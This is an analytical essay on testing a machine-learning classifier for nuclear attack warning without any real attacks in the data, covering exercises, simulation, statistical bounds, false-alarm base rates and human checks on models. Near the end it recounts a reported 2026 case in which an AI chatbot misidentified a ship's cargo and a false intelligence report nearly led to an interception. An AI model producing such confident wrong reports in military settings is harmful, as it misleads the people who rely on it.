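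Crews have good reason to expect an attack in an exercise. Frank Nuño, a naval officer who had served in nuclear command and control, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on detonation sensors, describe the usual pattern in *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 article in War on the Rocks. Planners script the exercise months ahead. Political friction leads to a higher alert status, extra staff join the crews, and the crisis worsens until the nuclear exchange everyone expects. If the classifier received the alert status as an input, it could learn from such exercises that attacks happen only after a long build-up.

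Nuño and Standley also write that many crew members don't believe a surprise attack will happen and treat exercises as an obligation of the job. They say training rewards perfect execution and rarely deals with the unexpected, so in a real attack an operator would still ask "is this for real?" Their article is an opinion piece based on experience, not a survey. But Hart and Goldwater raised a similar doubt in 1980, asking whether controllers who were good at recognising false data could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. If crews mostly follow checklists, a classifier trained on their verdicts will learn the checklist, which engineers could write into software directly.

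The article's remedy is to let commanders depart from the script and to run simulated surprise attacks, with cyberattacks and false information, at short notice. This would produce better labels, but it conflicts with the main safeguard adopted after 1979, warning everyone first. The November alarm was in effect a surprise exercise, and ten fighters took off in response. Planners could run surprise drills on equipment with no connection to the live system, but crews who go to a test building know that any attack they see there is simulated.

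A more modest improvement is to have half of the exercises simulate something other than a nuclear attack, such as a sensor fault, a missile test or a conventional barrage, without telling the crews which exercises these are. Their verdicts would then show whether they can distinguish a nuclear attack from other events. Crews would still expect an attack far more than on an ordinary night, so the team should also record which evidence changed their minds.

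Evaluations of possible real threats have produced better records of crews' judgement, though these may no longer exist. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 that officers called to evaluate possible threats to North America. The officers presumably had to judge most of these 147 cases without knowing whether the threat was real. Records of similar conferences today would be good evidence of how crews weigh doubtful data, but the correct answer has always been "no attack".

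### War games and simulated crises

In a war game, people play the governments in an invented crisis and decide what each would do. The resulting data include the decision to attack, which is assumed in a warning exercise. But a session that occupies thirty people for several days produces only one course of events, and the players know that nobody will die. The people playing the enemy also usually come from the organisers' own side.

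Software could simulate many more crises. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025), a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, proposes a simulation platform for American and British intelligence. Strategic warning means notice of a war, coup or other crisis days to years ahead, whereas a missile-warning crew has only minutes.

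They propose to build the platform in three phases:

1. Agencies collect consistent data on past and present conflicts, including the beliefs and biases of leaders.
2. Government and industry build separate models, and analysts compare the results.
3. A single platform combines the data, adds synthetic data, and runs thousands of simulations to find different ways in which a conflict might start.

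One argument for the platform is that examples are scarce. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that most existing collections hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, while a model of conflict would ideally have tens of thousands of events. Synthetic crises could broaden that record and suggest possibilities that analysts had not considered. Even a slightly earlier alert could give leaders time to prevent a crisis instead of reacting to it. The report also cites software that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The Taliban attacked often, so users could check the software's predictions against what happened.

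For nuclear attack, nobody can make that comparison, and more simulations don't help. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 simulated crises end in a nuclear attack (again invented). The rate is 3%, with a standard error of

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000) = 0.0017, or about 0.2 percentage points

This describes the simulator very precisely. If its simulated leaders are more cautious than real ones, the true rate could be 10%, and a million more runs would not reveal the error.

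Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge much of the difficulty. They contrast rare political events with cyclones, which forecasters can study as extensions of ordinary storms. They also note that leaders may act on impulse or hide their intentions, and that the third phase still needs a way to validate its methods. That phase also depends on better AI agents and a "standard model of conflict", a tested theory of how conflicts begin. Agents have become far more capable since April 2025, but no such theory seems to exist yet.

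In the second phase, they say, models need only be thought-provoking, not accurate. That standard is reasonable for a tool that gives analysts ideas, and a warning team could use simulated crises this way to find kinds of attack that its scenario writers had missed. But it is too low for data used to train a classifier to recognize an attack or estimate how likely one is.

One proposed way to validate the platform is to give it only the information available before a past crisis and check whether it predicts what followed. This is a fair test for wars and coups, because some crises lead to them and others don't, provided that the builders haven't tuned the platform to outcomes they already know. But no crisis since 1945 has ended in a nuclear attack, so a platform that never predicted one would pass.

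## Calculating what a test without real attacks can prove

The team now has thousands of simulated attacks and years of real recordings without an attack. Testing on the simulated attacks can show that the classifier misses at most a certain fraction of attacks, but only of the kind the simulator produces. The real recordings can measure false alarms directly. However, nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false even with a very low false alarm rate. All the rates and probabilities given here for the warning classifier are illustrative.

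### From no misses to an upper bound

Suppose the classifier misses a share p of attacks, and the team tests it on n independent attacks. It detects each one with probability 1 − p, so it detects all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. It has a simple approximation. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

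p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a particular complication.

| Attacks in the test, all detected | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | undefined |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

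The top row describes the real record, which contains no attacks. With n = 0, (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every p below 1, so the record is equally consistent with a classifier that catches nearly every attack and one that catches almost none. The confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0 to 1.

The other rows apply to simulated attacks. If a government required the classifier to report 99% of attacks, 300 simulated attacks without a miss would be just enough. One miss in 300 would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to 1.6%, and the team would then need about 475 runs with no more than one miss in total. Higher confidence also takes more runs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure, which gives 99% confidence that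 its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

This result depends on two conditions. The testers must recognise every failure, and each test case must be as likely to come up in the test as in real use. A team that writes its own simulated attacks can recognise every failure because it knows the right answer for each one, but it can't meet the second condition because nobody knows how likely each kind of attack is.

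The bound therefore applies only to the mix of attacks in the test. The earlier dataset has 3,600 simulated attacks, 100 for each of 36 combinations of conditions. If the classifier detects them all, the bound is about 0.08% for an enemy who picks a combination at random. But an enemy who knows the weakest combination would use it, and the test includes only 100 attacks of that kind, so the bound for that enemy is 3%.

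### When the test cases are not independent

The formula also assumes that each attack is an independent trial. Suppose the 3,600 attacks come from 36 scripts, each run 100 times with different random numbers. If the classifier classifies one run of a script correctly, it will probably classify the other 99 correctly, so those runs add little evidence.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With N runs in groups of m, the equivalent number of independent runs is

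N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 605 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 173 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 36 | 8% |

Even a small ρ makes the bound several times weaker. If the classifier detects every attack, the team can't estimate ρ from the results, because they are all the same. The team could instead check whether the classifier's scores vary less within a script than between scripts. The cautious choice is to count each script as one case, which gives a bound of 8%. Even that may be too low if the same few people wrote all 36 scripts.

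Testing several versions of a classifier and keeping one that passes also weakens the evidence. A classifier that misses 1% of simulated attacks has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 without a miss. If the team tests ten such versions on separate sets of 300, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should report how many versions it tested.

Engineers must restart the count of successful tests each time they repair the classifier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. If the classifier misses attack number 250 and the engineers retrain it, they can't count the 249 earlier successes for the retrained model, because a different model achieved them.

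### The simulator's own error

More runs reduce the uncertainty about how the classifier performs in the simulator. They don't reduce the difference between the simulator and the world. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, separate these effects for self-driving cars. They divide the difference between a failure rate estimated in simulation and one estimated on the road into three parts:

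1. chance variation in the simulated tests, which more simulation reduces
2. the simulator's bias, which stays the same until someone improves the simulator
3. chance variation in the road tests, which more driving reduces

In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to only 91%, but an improved simulator passes. Running 50,000 simulated scenarios then gives a very narrow interval, from 2.7% to 3.0%, but only for the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone give an interval from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

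A team working on Question B has no equivalent of the 500 real scenarios, so the best it can do is state its doubts as a probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that makes the classifier miss half of real attacks, and a 90% chance that the simulated miss rate is right:

overall miss rate = 0.9 × simulated miss rate + 0.1 × 50%

| Simulated attacks, all detected | Simulated miss rate (upper bound) | Overall miss rate |
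|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 5.0% |

A 10% chance of a simulator error sets a floor of 5%, so after the first few hundred runs the team would gain more from working on the simulator than from more runs. The floor would be 0.5% if the chance of such an error were 1%, and 15% if it were 30%. The team can't use test results to choose between these figures, because the 10% is a judgement about the simulator.

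The 5% is also an average of two very different cases. The classifier misses either almost no attacks or half of them, and the team doesn't know which. Someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier should see both cases as well as the average.

Bishop and colleagues give a more cautious version, in which any doubt counts as certain failure. If an expert has doubt x that the failure rate is below y, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

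x + y − xy

With 10% doubt about a miss rate of 0.1%, this comes to 10.1%. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, so even a little doubt can undermine a claim of a very low miss rate. To be sure of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Real experience can reduce this figure quickly. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any use, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1.05%. After only 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.057%, because a very unreliable system would probably have failed by then. But the 50 demands have to be representative of real use. Fifty more simulated attacks wouldn't help, since the expert doubts whether simulated attacks resemble real ones.

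One of the newest statistical methods, described in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026), would still need real attacks to narrow the range of possible miss rates. It was designed for robots that are expensive to test. For every possible failure rate, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that rate before each real trial. A collection of simulators guides the bets, but only real results settle them. At 95% confidence, the method rules out a rate once the money bet against it has grown to 20 units. The resulting interval is valid however poor the simulators are, and with 30 or fewer real trials it was about a third narrower than those from existing methods. With no real attacks to serve as trials, no bet is settled, so the money stays at one unit for every possible miss rate and the interval runs from 0 to 1, as before.

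Chen and Weng also review earlier methods that combine simulation with real tests. Some need real trials, often matched one to one with simulated ones. Another needs no matched trials, but its result is valid only if the team correctly assumes the size of the gap between simulation and reality. A team working on nuclear attack warning would have to use this last method, because no real attack has been recorded.

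*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It concludes that using real content in a simulation doesn't by itself establish that simulated and real tests would give the same verdict. Similarly, simulated attacks with real cloud backgrounds and sensor noise could still give the team a wrong estimate of the miss rate.

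### What would have to be true for the result to carry over

Learning theory offers a way to set out what the team is assuming. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study models that engineers train on one kind of data and use on another. Leaving out a term for limited sample size, their bound is

real error ≤ simulated error + ½ × distance + λ

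Error here means the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, including false alarms. If half the inputs in both the simulated and the real data are attacks, the miss rate can be as high as twice the error, which happens when every error is a miss.

**Simulated error.** The team can measure this by running the test.

Two models of the type the team is using may disagree more often on real inputs than on simulated ones, or less often. The **distance** between simulated and real inputs is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. If two models disagree on 5% of simulated inputs and 25% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.4. Models that agree in simulation could then behave quite differently in a real attack, and the simulated test wouldn't show which was right.

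**λ, the error of the best joint model,** is the smallest sum of error on simulated data and error on real data that any single model of this type can achieve. It is small if one model could do well on both kinds of data.

λ matters because simulated data can look exactly like real data and have the wrong labels. Suppose launches of five missiles make up 10% of the inputs in both datasets. The scenario authors label them all "accident", but in reality they would all be attacks. The distance could be 0, yet every model would be wrong about these launches in one dataset or the other, so λ would be at least 10%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point, that reducing the distance may not be enough when no model does well on both datasets.

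With a simulated error of 0.1%, a distance of 0.2 and a λ of 2%, the bound is 0.1% + 10% + 2% = 12.1%, which allows a miss rate of up to about 24%. But the team can't determine the distance or λ for attacks. Measuring the distance takes real inputs, which don't need labels. The team could get these for single launches, but no attack has been recorded. Estimating λ takes labelled real inputs, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a model from another source.

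In their experiment they ignored λ. They trained models to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books, and tested them on reviews of clothing. They could reasonably expect one model to work for both, because people praise all products in much the same words. A warning team could similarly argue that hundreds of intercontinental missiles heading for the country would be an attack in any simulator and in reality. That argument is good for very large attacks but much weaker for small ones, where the label depends on what a government intended.

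The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If a discriminator of the same type as the classifier could tell simulated attacks from real ones 95% of the time, half the distance would be at least 0.9, and the bound would allow an error of 90% or more. In the review experiment, the distance alone made the bound too loose to estimate the error for books and DVDs, but the models still learned something, so a high bound doesn't show that the classifier will fail.

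### False alarms and the rarity of attacks

To measure the false alarm rate on real recordings, the team counts the events that the classifier wrongly reports as an attack and divides by the total number of events. An event is anything the classifier has to score on Question B, whether a single launch or a large barrage.

But the crew needs to know something else, which is how likely an alarm is to be right. That also depends on how often attacks happen. If A is the chance of an attack in a year, E the number of events a year and f the false alarm rate per event, then for a classifier that misses no attacks

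share of alarms that are right = A / (A + E × f)

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, there are 1,000 events a year, and the classifier raises one false alarm per 10,000 events:

0.001 / (0.001 + 1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.001 / 0.101 ≈ 1%

This classifier would raise a false alarm about once in ten years. An attack would come about once in a thousand years, so there would be about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

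| Yearly chance of attack | Events a year | False alarm rate per event | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 50% |

The miss rate has less effect on this share. If the classifier missed half of all attacks, the 1% in the top row would fall to 0.5%. So the team can estimate how far to trust an alarm without knowing the miss rate, unless the classifier misses nearly all attacks.

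Nobody knows the yearly chance of attack, but the 3/n rule gives a rough upper limit. No country has suffered a nuclear attack in the past 81 years, so if every year carried the same independent risk, the 95% upper bound would be 3/81, or 3.7% a year. Even at that rate, only 27% of alarms in the first example would be correct.

To make an alarm as likely to be right as wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one per million events. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that takes 3 million attack-free events without a false alarm, which is 3,000 years at 1,000 events a year. More events a year wouldn't shorten the wait. An alarm is right half the time when E × f = A, so f has to be A/E. Demonstrating this takes 3E/A events, or

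3E/A ÷ E = 3/A years

Having more events doesn't shorten the demonstration, because more events also bring more chances of a false alarm. If the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 100, the demonstration takes 300 years. Whatever the yearly chance, it takes three times the average wait for an attack, so an attack would probably come before the team finished.

Old recordings help a little. If the archive has 50 years of usable events and the classifier wasn't trained on them, the team can run it on all of them in a few days. Simulated events could supply the missing millions of events, but the result would then depend on the simulator, as it does for missed attacks. The events also have to be independent, so ten readings triggered by one sunlit cloud in an hour are closer to one event than to ten.

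Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 for one week, with 20 events in that week. If the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 10,000 events, an alarm is right 83% of the time. If unusual military activity makes false alarms ten times as common, an alarm is right only 33% of the time. The record comes mostly from calm weeks, so it gives little evidence about which figure applies.

Question A doesn't have these problems with rarity. If 300 of the 1,000 events are missile launches and the classifier wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the others as a launch, more than 99.9% of its launch reports are right. A year of real data alone, with 300 independent launches and no misses, would also put an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate.

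### The first alarm after a clean record

Suppose the classifier goes ten years, or 10,000 events, without a false alarm and then reports an attack. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows why using the 3/n bound as the false alarm rate can be a mistake, even though it seems cautious.

Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. About 1 baby in 250,000 had the disorder. A false positive rate of 3/13,000 implied a chance of about 2% that she had it, while the observed rate of zero implied 100%. The three statisticians instead combined the screening record with medical experts' knowledge of the test to estimate a false positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which gave a chance of about 5%.

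The same happens with the warning classifier:

| False alarm rate used after 10,000 clean events | Chance that the first alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 (the upper bound) | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 (all rates equally likely beforehand) | 1% |
| 0 (the observed rate) | 100% |

A high estimate of the false alarm rate is cautious when the team is deciding whether to install the classifier, but when an alarm comes, it makes a real attack look less likely than it is. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of uncertainty instead of choosing the worst case. The team could work out a best estimate and a range for the warning crew beforehand, since nobody will have time to discuss them during an alarm.

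Even the 1% depends on an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, would double the figure to about 2%. Supposedly neutral assumptions can give quite different answers after a clean record.

### What a second sensor changes

A second sensor can make an alarm much more credible. Suppose the classifier works only from infrared data, and the crew treats its report as an alarm only if radar confirms it. If radar wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the classifier's false alarms, the combined rate is

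1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 million

An alarm is then right half the time instead of 1% of the time. Testing the two parts separately also looks much easier. Establishing a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 for the classifier takes 30,000 events without a false alarm, or 30 years. The radar test takes 300 such events, or about four months.

This shortcut works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. The 1 in 100 rate has to apply to the events that fool the classifier, and these may be harder for radar too. To check this directly, the team would need 300 false alarms from the classifier, which at one every ten years would again take 3,000 years.

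Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software when different teams separately write versions of a program as a safeguard. In experiments, such versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Infrared sensors and radar rely on different physics, which is a better reason to expect independence, but their data may still pass through the same computer.

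Suppose some share of the classifier's false alarms have a cause that also fools the radar, and radar wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the rest:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Share of confirmed alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 100% | 1% |

For Question A, the share with a common cause may be small, because sunlight on cloud doesn't produce a radar track. For Question B, it could be close to 100%. If the classifier mistakes a conventional barrage or a research rocket for a nuclear attack, radar will detect the same real objects in flight.

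The team can get some evidence on independence without waiting centuries by lowering the classifier's alarm threshold, replaying the archive, and checking how often radar would have confirmed the extra false alarms. These alarms would be weaker than those that pass the normal threshold, so the result would only be a guide. But if radar confirmed 20% of them, the assumed rate of 1% would be hard to defend.

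Requiring confirmation also increases missed attacks. If the classifier misses 5% of attacks and radar fails to confirm 10% of the rest in time, the combined system misses

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

Jamming, or missiles that are still below the radar's horizon, could make this worse.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor has the opposite arrangement, in which either of two protection systems can act alone. This reduces missed emergencies but causes more false alarms. That is a good trade for a reactor, where a false alarm means an unnecessary shutdown, but a false report of nuclear attack could be catastrophic. Bishop and colleagues recount that Sizewell's software system was meant to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, but in the early 1990s experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A simpler hardware system provided a second layer, and a review found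 that the plant would be safe enough if the software failed no more than once in 1,000 times. Extensive testing representative of real use later supported that figure.

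## Deciding what the classifier may be used for

The tests give the assessor, the official who must approve or refuse the classifier, much stronger evidence about launches than about attacks. Tests on real launches put an upper limit on how often the classifier misses a launch. For attacks, the assessor has only a rough false alarm rate and a miss rate that applies only inside a simulator. Because the evidence is so uneven, the assessor has to decide which jobs the classifier may do and what the crew should see when it does them, rather than approve or refuse it as a whole.

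### Confining the model to launch detection

The assessor could approve the Question A score and have the engineers remove the Question B score. This option has the best evidence because radar tracks and announcements are enough to determine most of the labels, a year of launches provides enough data to bound the miss rate at about 1%, and most errors become apparent once the classifier is in use.

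The two questions are hard to separate because an attack consists of launches. If the software wrongly judges a track false and deletes it, the crew will not see that missile and no later rule can be applied to it. The assessor should therefore approve the model for flagging or ranking doubtful tracks, but not for deleting them. The approval should also cover only the conditions in the recordings, which are single launches and conventional barrages, and not several hundred intercontinental missiles at once.

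Crews may also read more into the score than the assessor approved. A screen showing forty launches, each marked 0.99, looks like a warning of attack, although each score means only that the event is very probably a missile launch.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A second choice is to keep both scores but, when an input is unlike anything in the training data, withhold them and pass the raw data to people. In the earlier example of 300 silo missiles, the classifier gave the attack a score of 0.2, and some of the crew trusted that score. A message that the input was unfamiliar would have been much better than a falsely reassuring number.

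An out-of-domain tool like the one described earlier could trigger that message. If the engineers let it reject 5% of ordinary inputs, and there are 1,000 events a year, the crew will get about one rejected event a week.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work better when the input is very different from the training data. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, measures how often a method rates an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. In results published since 2023 for models trained on 1,000 kinds of object, the best methods scored about 96% on images that looked nothing like the training set, but only about 80% on new kinds of object that resembled the old ones. Later methods may have narrowed the gap.

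Some failures are harder to anticipate. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image is. The networks then rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than their training photographs. A featureless image from a jammed sensor might fool a warning classifier in the same way. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs in every case without assuming something about what those inputs look like.

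The classifier would probably reject a mass attack as unfamiliar, but a three-missile attack might look like an ordinary day of testing and get a confident low score. An enemy who knew about the rejection step would have a reason to prefer the smaller attack.

The team can test this step with real data, which is rarely possible for Question B. It could train a version of the classifier only on recordings from before April 2024, then run it on data from the first large Iranian barrage. If that version gives the barrage a confident score without flagging it as unfamiliar, the assessor has good reason to doubt that the classifier would flag a nuclear attack as unfamiliar.

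The hardest case would still go to the crew, so it needs access to the raw data and a practised procedure for rejected inputs.

### Learning only what is normal

The engineers could also train a model on peacetime activity alone and have it flag anything unusual, which would require no examples of attacks. But the model would only detect unusual activity, which is often harmless, and it could miss an attack that looks like normal activity.

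Take the simplest possible version, which only counts launches. US sensors detected over 6,000 in 2025, or about 16 a day. Suppose that the standard deviation is 8 a day:

anomaly score = (launches today − 16) / 8

A barrage of 200 missiles on top of an ordinary day scores 25. One extra missile from a submarine scores about 0.1, whatever its warhead. A real model would also use location and trajectory, which would help, but the same four cases would remain:

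| | No nuclear attack | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | A routine missile test | One armed missile fired from a usual test area |
| Looks unusual | The 1995 research rocket, the Oreshnik, the first Iranian barrages | A mass launch |

The Soviet Union tried something similar with intelligence reports in the early 1980s. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, cites an account in which some 300 operatives watched 292 indicators of a Western first strike, including whether Americans had moved their founding documents out of the National Archives. A primitive computer was then used to try to calculate whether the Soviet Union should strike first. In November 1983, NATO's exercise Able Archer simulated a nuclear attack, and according to Rautenbach the Soviet leadership believed it was cover for a real one. Historians disagree about how close this came to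 war. The exercise was unusual, so a good anomaly detector would have flagged it too, and the danger lay in treating the flag as evidence of hostile intent.

What counts as normal also changes. If engineers retrain the model on the 2026 war with Iran, it will rate barrages of a hundred missiles as less unusual. An enemy could exploit this by repeating a threatening exercise until nobody reacts. In 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and many Israeli officers thought its preparations for the October attack were another exercise.

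An anomaly detector can still be useful if a flag only prompts someone to look at the data. The flag should not raise the alert level by itself or add to a score for attack.

### Writing the attack rules by hand

The assessor could restrict trained models to Question A and have engineers write the rules for Question B themselves. One invented rule might be:

*Report a possible attack if data taken directly from the sensors show at least 20 missiles heading for the country, and radar has either confirmed one of them or could not yet have seen any.*

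The rule itself needs no training data because the impact points are calculated from ballistics. It would also have worked despite the merged exhausts in the earlier example, because the sensor software reported 90 events, well above 20, and their unusual brightness would not have affected the result.

The rule is weakest near its threshold. If the government lowers the threshold to five missiles, and the launch detector finds each missile independently 99% of the time, it finds all five with probability

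0.99⁵ = 0.951

The rule would then miss about 5% of five-missile attacks and every four-missile attack. No threshold can distinguish a conventional barrage from a nuclear one. But everyone involved can see the threshold of five, and officials can argue about it, change it and take responsibility for it.

Aviation has a way to combine rules with a neural network. Christensen and colleagues studied "safety nets" for collision avoidance, where a table gives the correct advice for every combination of conditions on a grid. The full table is too large for an aircraft's computer, so engineers proceed as follows:

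1. They train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run the network on every point of the grid.
3. They store the correct answer for each point where the network was wrong.
4. In flight, the software looks in this short list of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the points right. The list corrected the rest, so the whole system matched the original table at every grid point. It also used far less memory than the table, almost 1,000 times less for one of the two test systems.

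A warning team could copy this method but would gain little. The earlier example of six operating parameters has 11,520 cells, and a table with one answer per cell would fit in about 12 kilobytes, so the team would not need a network to compress it. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, so if the experts who filled in the table were wrong about what an attack looks like, the safety net would reproduce their mistake.

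### Admitting no trained model

Refusing all learned components would avoid every problem with training data. Little would be lost for Question B, since no government is known to use a trained model for that job. More could be lost for Question A, because most of the events crews have to sort are false alarms, and a tired analyst can also make mistakes.

Rautenbach lists complete exclusion among the "unsatisfactory solutions". One reason to agree is that warning is getting harder. Newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles may appear later on radar, and people have more sensor data to review in the same few minutes. Messmer argues, more hopefully, that faster analysis could give leaders extra time to decide and de-escalate.

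These are good arguments for using the classifier to help with sensor data, but they are much weaker for attack assessment, where quick answers have little value if nobody can show how often they are right.

### Crews have never seen an attack either

A strict data requirement seems to apply a double standard. No warning crew has seen a nuclear attack, and the software they use now has never processed data from one. Crews learn from exercises written by their own side's planners, much as a classifier would learn from simulated attacks. If the lack of real examples disqualifies the classifier, it ought to disqualify the crews and the existing software too, which would leave the country with no warning system.

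The usual reply is that people can inspect rules, and crews can use context, whereas a trained model's behaviour depends on its data. Messmer contrasts rule-based systems, which are consistent and repeatable, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. The standard example of someone using context is Petrov, who doubted a missile warning in 1983.

Each part of this reply is only partly true. A frozen network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so repeatability doesn't really distinguish it from hand-written software. Inspection also has limits. Rautenbach cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code even after rigorous testing. At that rate, hand-written warning software with a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors. And someone who reads a rule can learn what the software will do, but not whether 20 missiles is the right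 number.

Developers can prove some things about a network's behaviour instead of relying entirely on data. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex, a tool used to prove ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks. A warning team might try to prove that adding another missile aimed at the country never lowers the attack score. This would rule out some absurd errors, but the computing time grows exponentially with the network's size, and someone still has to think of each property.

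The claim about context is the most persuasive part, because people can look for information that nobody planned to give them. In 1979, officers compared displays and checked the sensors directly. A classifier with fixed inputs can't seek out more information. But one famous success like Petrov's is little evidence of how often crews would get it right.

People also seem to be worse at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Exercises let a crew see simulated attacks more often, but only in sessions where the crew expects one.

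So the objection rules out any requirement that every part of a warning system must have learned from real attacks, but it doesn't show that a trained model deserves as much trust as people looking at the sensor data. Crews can at least explain a judgement and be challenged on it, and a second crew may notice what the first one missed, whereas every copy of a classifier makes the same mistake on the same input.

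### People checking a model

Many proposals have a model advise and a person decide. This works only if the person can disagree with the model. Messmer points out that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop.

Falcone and colleagues explain why attack warning would make the problem worse. A system that reports "no attack" is right every day, so its operators come to trust it more than they should. They trust it still more when they no longer see the original data. A classifier may show an officer only its verdict, whereas an officer reading a radar screen has to decide whether a missile is there. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students watching simulated flight instruments noticed 97% of certain events when they had no computer aid, but 59% when they had an aid that failed to flag those events.

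A case from spring 2026 shows how far an error can get with people involved at every stage. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to this report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026) summarises their investigation for CNN in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*:

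1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
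5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened "under direct human supervision".

The case is relevant to the argument about context because the chatbot had public and secret information about the ship, background that a sensor classifier lacks, and still produced the wrong conclusion. The familiar format apparently made that conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work, and a score of 0.98 on a crew's usual display could have the same effect. The case gives no error rate for the classifier, because a chatbot that interprets documents is a different technology from a classifier trained on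 infrared data.

Human checking eventually worked because officials had access to the original intelligence and time to review it before anyone boarded. A missile crew would have about three minutes, and if it could see only the classifier's score, it would have no original evidence to check.

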